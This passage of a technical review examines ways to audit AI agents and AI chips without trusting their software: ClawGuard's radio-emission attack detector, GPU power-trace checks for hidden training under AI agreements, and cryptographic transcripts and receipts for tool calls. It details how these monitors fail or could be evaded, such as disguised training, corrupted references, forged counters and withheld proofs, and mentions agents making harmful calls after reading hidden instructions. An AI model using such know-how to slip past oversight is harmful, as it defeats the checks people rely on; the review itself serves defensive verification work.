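The main result comes from 11,800 recordings, 1,650 of attacks and 10,150 of normal work. The detector's AUC was 0.9945. At the threshold the group selected, it flagged all 1,650 attacks and 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118. At stricter thresholds that kept the false positive rate to 1% or less, it caught about 99% of attacks.

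An AUC of 0.9945 means a randomly chosen normal recording outscored a randomly chosen attack 0.55% of the time. On average, about 56 of the 10,150 normal recordings outscored a given attack. A stricter threshold could therefore remove only some of the false alarms without missing a large share of the attacks.

The 1,650 attack recordings were repeats of the same small set of attacks. The group's standard test leaves out only one collection cycle at a time, so each attack in the test has normally appeared in the training data too. The result therefore measures how well ClawGuard recognises attacks it has already seen. The group reports no test that held out an entire type of attack.

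The attacks are realistic. The full benchmark by Hu and colleagues has 60 scenarios, which succeeded 87% of the time on average against four leading language models. AgentSentinel stopped 79.6% of attacks. This is lower than ClawGuard's 100%, but AgentSentinel had a harder task because it had not trained on recordings of the same attacks and had to step in before the harm occurred.

### What an alarm would mean in use

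About one recording in seven was an attack in the main test, so 93% of the alarms were real. Attacks on a working computer would be much rarer. The share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the share of recordings that contain an attack, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If one recording in 1,000 is an attack, ClawGuard's rates give

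0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0116) ≈ 0.079

or about one real alarm in 13. Among 100,000 recordings, ClawGuard would catch all 100 attacks and raise about 1,159 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, less than a tenth of the reported rate.

Monitoring a host continuously in 20-second recordings would produce 4,320 recordings a day and, at a false-alarm rate of 1.16%, about 50 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate each alarm without relying on the host's logs, because ClawGuard is meant for situations where those logs can't be trusted.

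In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same problem for an office network with a couple of dozen users. Such a network might produce a million log entries a day, perhaps 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

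The detector's probabilities would also be too high in everyday use, where attacks are rarer than in the experiments. Gan and colleagues found that the probabilities matched the data closely, so about half of the recordings given a 50% chance of being an attack were attacks. But that match depends on how common attacks are. A recording that has a 50% chance of being an attack when 14% of recordings are attacks has only about a 0.6% chance when one in 1,000 is.

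### Recognising the session instead of the attack

The group also measured what its 320 features responded to, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature X is known. With 16 equally likely skills, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A feature that narrowed the possibilities to eight would carry 1 bit of information about the skill.

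In the sixteen-skill collection, the features carried on average about 18 times more information about when a recording was made (its collection cycle) than about which skill the laptop was running. Temperature and background radio noise vary from cycle to cycle, and their effects were larger than the differences between most skills.

This is why ClawGuard corrects for drift and why the group tests on cycles left out of training. If recordings from one cycle appeared in both training and testing, a classifier could score well by recognising the cycle. The temperature correction seems to contribute little. It raised the macro-averaged F1 by 0.018 in the three-skill test, and an attack detector scored the same with or without it.

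Leaving out one cycle doesn't help if all the attacks come from one set of sessions and all the normal work from another. Suppose the antenna was slightly closer to the laptop during the attack sessions. The attack cycles that remain in the training data were also recorded with the antenna closer, so the classifier can label the left-out cycle correctly from the antenna's position alone.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a similar error in software that detects malicious Android apps. A classifier trained on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores caught 96% of the malicious apps, but 85% when both kinds came from Google Play. One of the five features it relied on most to identify harmless apps was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned where an app came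 from.

ClawGuard's smaller collections carry the same risk. The two collections of ordinary skills contain no attacks and use 8-second recordings, while the attack pilot contains no ordinary skills and uses 20-second recordings. ClawGuard combined part of the sixteen-skill collection with the attack pilot to test four versions of the detector, which labelled each recording as background, normal work or attack. Overall accuracy was between 92.5% and 94.0%. The detectors correctly labelled 83% to 86% of attacks, but only 14% to 25% of background recordings.

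Overall accuracy is the average of the three classes' results, weighted by the number of recordings in each. Results for attacks and background were both below this average, so each detector must have labelled more than 92% of the normal recordings correctly. Normal work was therefore the easiest class to recognise, and it was also the class that came from a separate collection. The detectors may have relied partly on differences between the collections, although normal work may also differ from attacks in ways that are easy to measure.

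Detection was much weaker in the one test that Gan and colleagues describe as taking place within a single session. They recorded 30 tasks in which they induced the agent to call a malicious version of a file-deletion tool. A classifier applied to each 20-second recording as a whole caught 55% of the attacks, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.67. The group attributes the improvement from 55% to 83% to analyzing recordings in half-second pieces. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different recordings, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

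It is unclear how much the problem affects the main result. The three smaller laptop collections contain 1,951 recordings in total, so even if the main collection includes them all, more than 10,000 of its recordings came from elsewhere. Gan and colleagues do not say whether attacks and normal work shared sessions in those other recordings. Because the session strongly affects the features, differences between sessions may have raised the headline figures, but no published test measures this effect.

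Some evidence also weighs against it. If ClawGuard's per-cycle correction works as intended on new cycles, it should remove a constant difference between sessions. The length of the recordings matters less than it might seem, because the classifier always examines half-second pieces.

The size of the main collection also suggests that most of its recordings lasted eight seconds. It occupies 7.82 terabytes, or about 639 megabytes per recording, and eight seconds of signal from both radios takes 640 megabytes. If all 1,650 attack recordings had lasted 20 seconds, the total would have been about 9.4 terabytes. Many of them were therefore probably eight seconds long too, although the group describes the lengths as mixed.

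### The clock behind the 1.8 GHz signal

The main collection has a second weakness. Gan and colleagues themselves found that the 1.8 GHz signal partly reflected how Linux was managing the processor's clock.

The first frequency survey used a governor called ondemand, which estimates how busy the processor is from the share of time it spends working. According to Wysocki, ondemand then generally sets the clock speed in proportion to that load, and goes straight to the maximum when the load passes a threshold. If the clock can run at anything from 0.6 to 1.8 GHz, a processor that is busy a third of the time would run at about 1 GHz, and the clock's main signal would fall far outside the 20 MHz slice that the radio records around 1.8 GHz. When heavier work arrives, the governor raises the clock to 1.8 GHz and a strong signal appears, so the radio detects the change in workload only through the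 governor's response to it.

When the group fixed the clock speed, the signal around 1.8 GHz hardly differed between an idle and a busy computer, but the main detector depended heavily on this frequency range. Five neighbouring bands there accounted for most of the random forest's feature importance, and removing them lowered the AUC substantially.

The main result could still be correct for a laptop with the same power settings, because the governor responds to the work. But it responds mainly to how busy the processor is, so two tools that keep the processor equally busy may produce similar signals. The signal can also change while the work stays the same, since a processor may slow down to save power or avoid overheating.

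The group tested the detector on the new collection, at 80 MHz and 800 MHz, using the 14 attack classes that remained after filtering the recordings by their event markers.

| Measure | Half-second pieces | Whole recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks labelled as attacks (attack recall) | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| Background labelled as background | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 83.6% | 88.3% |

Gan and colleagues consider this result more relevant to real use than the main one, because they chose the frequencies by measurement. They also point out that most of the errors were false alarms, which are safer than missed attacks. But the false alarm rate was high. Background recall was 70%, so the detector labeled 30% of background recordings as attacks, compared with 1.16% of normal recordings in the main test.

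The two rates measure different things because the new collection contains attacks and idle periods but no ordinary skills. The detector had to distinguish attacks from a nearly idle computer, which should be easier than distinguishing them from legitimate work. The experiment can't show whether the detector recognises attacks specifically or responds to any activity. The group has published no false positive rate for ordinary work at the new frequencies.

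The 30% false positive rate also appears to come from very few background recordings. The three percentages for whole recordings are consistent with each other only if about 90% of the recordings were attacks, and they fit a test with 93 attacks and ten background recordings, one for each cycle. ClawGuard's results by cycle support this reading, because in three of the ten cycles the detector called every piece of background an attack. With only ten background recordings, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With so many attacks in the test, a detector that called everything an attack would have been about 90% accurate, slightly better than ClawGuard's 88.3%.

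### Naming the tool that ran

An alarm from the attack detector indicates that a recording resembles an attack but doesn't identify the tool that produced it. ClawGuard would have to identify the tool to replace a log entry. The group tested whether it could do this for ordinary skills, using the original frequencies.

With three skills to choose from, ClawGuard reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.894, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. The result was stable across five random seeds. The choice of skills probably helped, because in the larger collection the best sets of three broad categories, such as background activity, software builds and sensor checks, scored only 0.74 to 0.79.

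With all sixteen skills, the score fell to 0.146. Guessing would give about 0.06, so the radio signal carried some information about the skill, but far too little to write a log.

The sixteen skills form 120 pairs, and the group trained a separate classifier for each pair to tell the two skills apart. Guessing at random gives an F1 of about 0.5.

| F1 for a pair of skills | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
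| Above 0.80 | 12 |
| 0.55 to 0.80 | 71 |
| Below 0.55 | 37 |

Building a software release was the easiest skill to distinguish. It scored 0.956 against compressing old logs, 0.947 against checking sensors and 0.941 against system maintenance. The hardest pair to distinguish was analysing a database and streaming video, at 0.435, even though a person would consider them very different tasks.

Gan and colleagues say the sixteen-skill score is low because different skills can make similar physical demands on the hardware. They also suggest that better features or training methods might raise it, which implies that the method is partly responsible. The session effect probably contributes too, because the much larger differences between cycles make differences between skills hard to find.

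Errors in an audit trail accumulate over a workflow. If the F1 of 0.894 with three possible skills is roughly the chance of naming each skill correctly, and errors are independent, ClawGuard would get all five entries in a five-step workflow right about 57% of the time. With sixteen possible skills and a score of 0.146, it would almost never do so.

A trusted plan would make the task easier, because the monitor would only have to decide whether the signal fits the expected skill. Gan and colleagues propose using skill evidence only where signatures differ clearly. The radios would have a good chance of detecting a host that compressed logs when the plan called for a software build, but would be unlikely to detect one that streamed video when it should have analysed a database. Only a tenth of the pairs in the experiment scored above 0.80, so this approach would miss many substitutions.

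### The tests that failed

The paper's appendix reports several failures that help show where ClawGuard works. In one, the group trained a simple classifier to distinguish recordings of ordinary skills in the sixteen-skill collection from recordings in an attack collection. It was 99.3% accurate but caught none of the 11 attacks in the test, and its macro-averaged F1 was 0.498. A program that always answered "normal" would get the same scores on 1,529 normal recordings and 11 attacks.

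The classifier failed to separate the two kinds of recording even though they came from different collections. Mixing collections therefore does not guarantee a high score, at least when attacks are this rare in the data.

Three standard kinds of one-class detector also failed, with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. One measures how far a recording lies from the average of permitted work, and another measures how easily random divisions of the data isolate the recording. Gan and colleagues explain that ordinary skills vary so much that many attacks fall within their normal range.

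ClawGuard therefore needs training examples of attacks, which the defender has to create and record in advance. The one-class results give no reason to expect it to detect an attack unlike those examples.

The Raspberry Pi test produced results close to guessing. The group ran the 22 attack skills on the Pi, tuned the radios to 248 MHz and 800 MHz, and used a classifier to identify the skill. The macro-averaged F1 was 0.082, with a confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.114, which includes the 0.045 expected from guessing among 22 skills. The F1 was zero for 14 skills. Grouping the skills into six or three broader classes raised the score, but only by as much as it raised the score expected from guessing.

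The 155 recordings gave the classifier about seven examples of each skill, too few to show that a Pi's emissions carry no useful information. The host, frequencies and recording sessions also all differed from those in the laptop tests, so Gan and colleagues could not tell which change mattered most. They present the Pi test as a test of ClawGuard's limits and draw no accuracy figure from it.

They also trained a classifier on one run of the Pi experiment and tested it on a cycle from another run. Its macro-averaged F1 was zero, meaning it did not identify a single recording correctly. A cycle contains only about 22 recordings, and guessing would get all of them wrong about a third of the time, so zero is not clearly worse than chance. Still, nothing the classifier learned in the first run visibly helped it in the second.

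Of the 605 features that the group compared, 26 had shifted by more than 0.8 standard deviations in the Pi data, including one that had shifted by 6.7. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that ClawGuard's ability to work on a different device or on a different day remains limited unless the operator recalibrates it.

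## Checking declared work on an AI chip from its supply current

One-class detectors did little better than chance in the ClawGuard experiments, but one has done far better on an AI chip, which runs a narrower range of work. Four studies published between June and November 2026 used measurements from real chips to test how much power draw reveals about a chip's work. The researchers wanted to help inspectors enforce agreements on AI. Like an auditor of tool calls, these inspectors would need to check a computer's activity without trusting its software.

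### What an inspector would check

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs while allowing inference. The chips' operator, a company or a state, would declare what each chip was running, and an outside inspector, usually called the verifier, would check the declaration.

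*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI chip use into confirming that declared uses are accurate and permitted, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six largely independent ways to do this, one of which relies on sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around such sensors until researchers solve several technical problems. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists power measurements among its verification methods, but treats them as a source of clues that inspectors would need to combine with measures such as tamper-proof cameras and in-person visits.

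### Why tool calls are harder to check

An agent's language model runs on a GPU, often in a distant data centre, but its tools run mostly on the host's central processor (CPU). Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured five agent systems and found that tool processing on the CPU took up to 88% of the total time. Even when the model and tools share one machine, as in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), a probe on the GPU's power supply measures the model's calculations but not the file reads and database searches, which happen on the CPU.

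The work on the CPU is also far more varied. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) tested ten agent frameworks, the software packages that connect a language model to its tools, on the same 11 coding tasks. CAMEL started about 3 programs per tool call, while MetaGPT started about 117. The framework explained 53% of the variation in peak memory use, and the task only 4%. In one framework, 30% of tool calls were text searches, and in another, 55% ran Python, a general-purpose programming language. The signature of a tool call may therefore depend heavily on the framework, and a label such as "ran Python" could cover thousands of different activities.

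A GPU that serves a language model does fewer kinds of work. It alternates between processing a user's prompt (prefill) and generating the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode), and it is idle between requests. An agreement could also require the operator to declare every kind of work in advance, so that anything else would count as an anomaly. That would be hard for an operator whose agent chooses each step as it goes.

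### Telling training from inference

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a probe outside a GPU could distinguish training from inference (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). They clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The coil is a loop that produces a voltage when the current in the cable it surrounds changes. It needs no electrical contact with the wires, but it can't measure a steady current.

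Each recording lasted five seconds, with about 10 million measurements per second. The 930 recordings included 510 of training and 170 of inference, with each of 17 language models running inference and three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 other activities, such as sorting numbers, copying data and leaving the chip idle.

A program reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which described how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. None of them depended on the overall strength of the current. One random forest classified the work as AI or not, and a second classified the AI work as training or inference. In the main test, Gargiulo and Kulp used language models that had not been used to train the forests. Accuracy was 97%, compared with 55% for a classifier that always predicted "training", and the macro-averaged F1 was 0.955.

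Training stands out because each step includes work that inference doesn't need. The chip first runs the model on some text (the forward pass), then calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's errors (the backward pass), and finally changes the parameters accordingly (the optimizer update). Inference consists only of forward passes. The chip's current dips briefly during the optimizer update, probably because the chip spends much of that time waiting for memory. This dip was the most recognisable part of training.

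Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 measurements per second, accuracy was still 95%, so an inspector probably wouldn't need very fast equipment.

The method was weaker against some disguised training. The forests detected 48% to 88% of cases with one kind of disguise they had not been trained on, though adding a test for the optimizer update's dip raised this to at least 98%.

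All the recordings came from a single chip, and each contained one kind of work running in a loop. The inference recordings contained only passes similar to prefill, but a chip that answers users' questions also decodes. Gargiulo and Kulp also point out that inspectors would need physical access to the chip, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. ClawGuard avoids that difficulty because the computer's owner wants the monitor to work, whereas here the chip's owner is the party under suspicion.

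### The chip's own counters

GPUs already measure their own power use, so inspectors could in principle do without a probe. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that reads nine of Nvidia's built-in counters once per second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the most powerful data-centre chips.

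The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. It was more than 99% accurate on each GPU model even when all its training data came from the other eight. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised training workloads it had not seen.

These results hold only if the counter readings have not been falsified. The readings pass through software on the monitored computer, and an operator who controls that software can change them, just as an attacker on a compromised host can forge an agent's log. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and state that their method would need hardware that protects the counters from tampering, authenticates the readings on their way to the verifier and checks the monitoring software.

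The study is still useful evidence for probes outside the chip, because it shows that training has recognisable physical effects on many kinds of GPU. This makes it less likely that Gargiulo and Kulp's result was peculiar to the one H200 they tested.

### Recognising only the declared work

Both methods depend on labelled examples of forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses an alternative called a signature check. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chip, then looks for later activity that doesn't match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to report the first test of this idea using measurements from outside the chip.

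Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe as Gargiulo and Kulp but made much longer recordings, totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle periods for one small language model with 168 million parameters. Other recordings contained undisguised training, training hidden in several ways, and calculations unrelated to AI.

The detector was an isolation forest, which measures how easily random divisions of the data isolate a recording. It is one of the one-class methods that failed for ClawGuard. The forest scored five-second windows of the signal, each reduced to 25 numbers, and gave higher scores to windows that looked less like the declared work.

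Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work. During monitoring, a new window began every second. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

The main test used recordings from a separate day, which included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. That median covers only 141 episodes, because in the other 47 an alarm was already on when the episode began, possibly left over from the previous one.

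The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during an idle period. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and spent just under half an hour decoding. The test day included no prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms during decoding, but with so little data the true rate there could still be as high as 6.3 per hour, at 95% confidence. Finding out whether the rate is tolerable would take many more hours of recordings from a busy chip.

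The result held across a range of thresholds. When Kimpson varied the 5% figure between 1% and 10%, the monitor still detected all 188 episodes, with no false alarms during decoding and at most four during idle periods. But some declared windows scored close to undeclared ones. Declared windows ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, and undeclared ones from 0.66 to 0.71.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work from the same chip. It also found all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the half hour of decoding. Kimpson then rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings, with somewhat lower accuracy than they had reported. The version trained to recognise disguises mislabelled every window of declared prefill as training. The version not trained to recognise them mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill windows but missed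 one run of hidden training completely. A classifier can therefore perform well on its own test data and still fail on permitted work from another source.

An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a run that went through the steps of training but discarded the changes to the model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

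### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on an accurate reference, so Kimpson also tested it with incomplete or corrupt references. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

The reference consists of two sets of recordings. The detector learns from one, and the verifier uses the other to choose the alarm threshold.

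| Work the detector learned from | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode and idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |

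When both parts contained only decode, the detector had no data from an idle chip and flagged it as suspicious. The constant alarms made the monitor useless but revealed the mistake.

Adding idle recordings only to the set used to choose the threshold hid the mistake. These recordings were still unfamiliar to the detector, so they received high scores and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. This stopped the idle chip from setting off the alarm, but hidden training no longer set it off either. A verifier could easily make this error in good faith by recording all the permitted work but using some of it in only one part of the reference.

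The monitor also failed without warning when the reference recording contained training, which could happen if the operator acted dishonestly while the verifier was recording. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording. An auditor of an agent's host would face a similar risk if an attacker already controlled the host when the reference was recorded.

A lack of alarms is therefore poor evidence that a monitor works. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training (a positive control). The working monitor flagged all of it, while the monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17%, so one such test would have exposed the fault. The test is less useful against a corrupt reference, because in some of Kimpson's experiments the monitor still recognised ordinary training but missed hidden training that looked more like permitted work.

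### Signatures from one day to the next

A verifier would want to use the same reference for weeks or months. Kimpson's recordings covered only a few days, but they give some indication of how stable the signatures are.

Kimpson recorded decode in five runs on four days. The full detector flagged 5 of the 850 windows, the first window of each run. Three of the runs were part of the reference, which makes the result look better than it would in use, but the detector flagged only 0.6% of windows from the other two.

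References from a single session did much worse. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson built a reference from ten windows spread over about four minutes of one decode run, and repeated this with runs from three different days. On average, each reference flagged 11% of the rest of its own run and 29% of decode from the other days. The small number of windows probably explains much of the 11%. The rise to 29% suggests the signal also changed between sessions, even though the chip was doing the same kind of work.

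Some of that change may have come from differences in how Kimpson made the recordings. Kimpson made two of the runs two days apart using the same procedure, and a reference built from either one flagged 22% of the other. Kimpson concludes that a reference should cover several sessions, as the full detector's did. ClawGuard's recordings also varied from session to session.

Idle periods were less consistent than decode. The full detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the following day. An idle chip draws little current, so small disturbances matter more. Kimpson's recorder also had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure, which can appear as false lower frequencies. This effect was negligible during training but may have dominated the idle recordings, which were among those used to set the alarm threshold.

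The experiment used one chip and one small model. An operator that served many models would have to declare many more kinds of work, and the verifier would have to record them all. Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the list grows. Permitting more kinds of work would probably narrow the gap between permitted and forbidden signals, which was already small.

Inspectors might also have to measure further from the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that real agreements will rarely allow a probe on each GPU, and that metering a rack or a whole building is more realistic. They developed a way to detect large training runs in a building's total power draw by their rhythm, a step repeated about once per second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, all the power data was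 simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

### Why one power trace fits many computations

A power trace can help to identify a kind of work without revealing how much of it a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power measurement could rule out. They started from the formula for dynamic power, αCV²f. A chip that completes N operations per clock cycle has an operation rate of F = Nf. Replacing f with F/N and adding the chip's other power use gives

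P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N

Here P is total power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is overhead, such as leakage and cooling.

A meter measures only P, so it can't separate r from F. A chip that performs a few operations that each use a lot of energy may draw as much power as one that performs many that each use little. Suppose the meter reads 300 watts, of which 60 are overhead. The other 240 watts could power 218 trillion operations per second at 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 110 trillion at 2.19 picojoules each.

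Kimpson and colleagues measured both of these energy figures on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, while it multiplied tables of 16-bit numbers. The energy used varied mainly with the values being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. The number format made an even larger difference. Across all the formats and data they tried, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, a range of about 25 to 1. A more accurate meter would not remove this uncertainty, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

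The uncertainty matters because the verifier has to accept any amount of energy that the declared work could plausibly have used. If the operator declares C operations, the most hidden operations that could fit within that allowance is

C_hidden = [(r_max − r_min) × C + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. On the A100, with declared work in 16-bit numbers, the three costs were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty about each declared operation could therefore cover about two hidden ones.

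The chip also needs enough time to do both kinds of work, which sets a second limit. Under both limits, Kimpson and colleagues found that the hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work. If the chip could do 100 trillion declared operations during the measurement, the power trace could be consistent with up to 116 trillion hidden ones. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use simpler number formats, which the chip processes faster.

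This is a worst case because it assumes the least favourable value of every quantity at once. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues confirmed that hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity could go unnoticed. The most a real chip could hide from such a check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity, so power alone is a weak measure of total computation.

The bound falls if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

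| Added condition | Most hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier has measured the declared work's energy cost by running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, with data in its memory | 0.059 |

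A limit of 0.059, or about 6% of capacity, would be useful, but inspectors can't yet meet the conditions for it. Rerunning the declared work leaves the limit close to 1 unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, and no method of checking that speed is ready for use. The third condition is an assumption about work that the verifier can't see. All the energy readings also came from the A100's own counter, which Kimpson and colleagues trusted as a laboratory instrument but an inspector could not.

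These bounds apply to total energy, so they don't contradict the success of the signature check, which uses the shape of the signal. An auditor of tool calls could also learn something from the shape, but would find it hard to narrow the remaining possibilities by rerunning the work. A verifier can repeat a GPU calculation with the same inputs and measure the energy it uses, whereas repeating a tool call might send a second email or make a second payment, and a web search might return different results the next day.

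## Other evidence of an agent's actions: cryptographic transcripts, secure processors and network taps

Power and radio recordings reveal little about a tool call's arguments or results. Cryptographic evidence can supply those details, and some of it remains reliable even if the host is dishonest, because another party holds the keys. As with emissions, the test for each kind is whether it establishes which tool ran, when, in what order, and with what arguments and result.

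### Transcripts that the host can't forge

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) developed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a system for agents that run on other people's computers. They assume that the host is fully malicious. It may replace the agent's language model, change the agent's inputs, invent outputs or selectively hide real ones, but it can't break standard cryptography. Their main concern is a dishonest operator, and they cite cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The same assumption covers an honest operator whose machine an attacker has taken over. They do assume that the outside services the agent calls are trustworthy, including the company that runs its language model.

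A verifier starts with an agent identity document, which lists the agent's language model and tools and specifies how to check the output of each. In one example, a trading agent's document names GPT-4o as the model and gives the public key of the party that vouches for calls to it. A committee of seven vouches for the agent's price data. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document, a short number that changes if anyone alters the text. A host that swapped in another model would therefore fail the checks for that identity.

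Most remote calls use TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS assures the host that a reply came from the right server, but a saved copy of the reply proves nothing to anyone else. Both ends hold the same secret keys, so a dishonest host could invent a reply and encrypt it just as the server would have. VET solves this by adding a third party, the notary, to the host's side of the connection:

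1. The host and the notary open the connection together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends its request and reads the reply. The notary takes part in the encryption but can't read the contents or tell which service the host has contacted.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the transcript without revealing it.
4. The host shows the verifier the transcript, hiding secrets such as passwords. The verifier checks it against the notary's signature and the agent identity document.

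The service doesn't have to change anything. If the agent in the contract example sent its email through a web service, the transcript could show the recipient, the text and the service's reply.

The call to the language model also has a transcript, so a verifier can compare the tool call the model requested with the one the host made. ClawGuard's design assumes that a trusted record of the agent's plan already exists, whereas VET records the model's decisions as the task proceeds. That record would include any harmful call the model requested after reading hidden instructions in a document.

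### What VET costs and what it misses

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for short messages to five language models.

| Model | Direct call | First notarised call | 32nd notarised call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

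They say notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. That was true of the first call, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceeded that ratio. The delay grows because each request to a model repeats the conversation so far, and the notary's work increases with the amount of data. Summarising older messages would limit the growth. The group's own notaries also accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, roughly 10,000 words of plain text, so a long contract might not fit.

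A more serious problem for an audit is that the host chooses which calls to prove. VET authenticates the outputs that a verifier receives, but doesn't guarantee that the host has disclosed them all. In the contract example, the attacker would have no reason to involve a notary when sending the passwords to an outside server, so the theft would leave no transcript. VET also doesn't yet protect against a host presenting an old proof as a new one, which weakens it as evidence of when a call happened.

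Local actions, such as reading a file or running a command, involve no TLS connection and so fall outside these transcripts. VET's framework allows other kinds of proof for local tools, but Grigor and colleagues tested only remote calls. They estimate that a purely cryptographic proof of a local computation takes 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation. Proving one result from a tiny neural network, with 61,000 parameters, takes about 15 seconds. Such a proof also suits a calculation better than a file read, where an auditor needs to know what was on the disk.

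### Receipts from the service

The service that receives a call can also keep the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service signs a receipt for each call with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log designed to expose any later change. An attacker who controls the host doesn't have access to the service's key, so they can't forge a receipt.

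A receipt records the type of action, the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. The hashes keep the receipt small, at 467 bytes, but limit what it reveals. An owner who has a copy of the intended email can hash it and check whether the service received the same one. If an attacker changed the recipient, the hashes would differ, but the receipt wouldn't show the new address.

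Unlike a VET transcript, a receipt doesn't depend on the host to produce it. If an attacker used the agent's credentials to make an extra payment through a participating bank, the bank would issue a receipt for that payment too. But neither an attacker's own server nor a local tool would issue one. A dishonest service could issue false receipts, and Sello can't yet prove that the log has returned every receipt the owner asked for.

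Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The difficulty is that services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that when one company's agent passes work to another's, both companies would also need records that an auditor can match.

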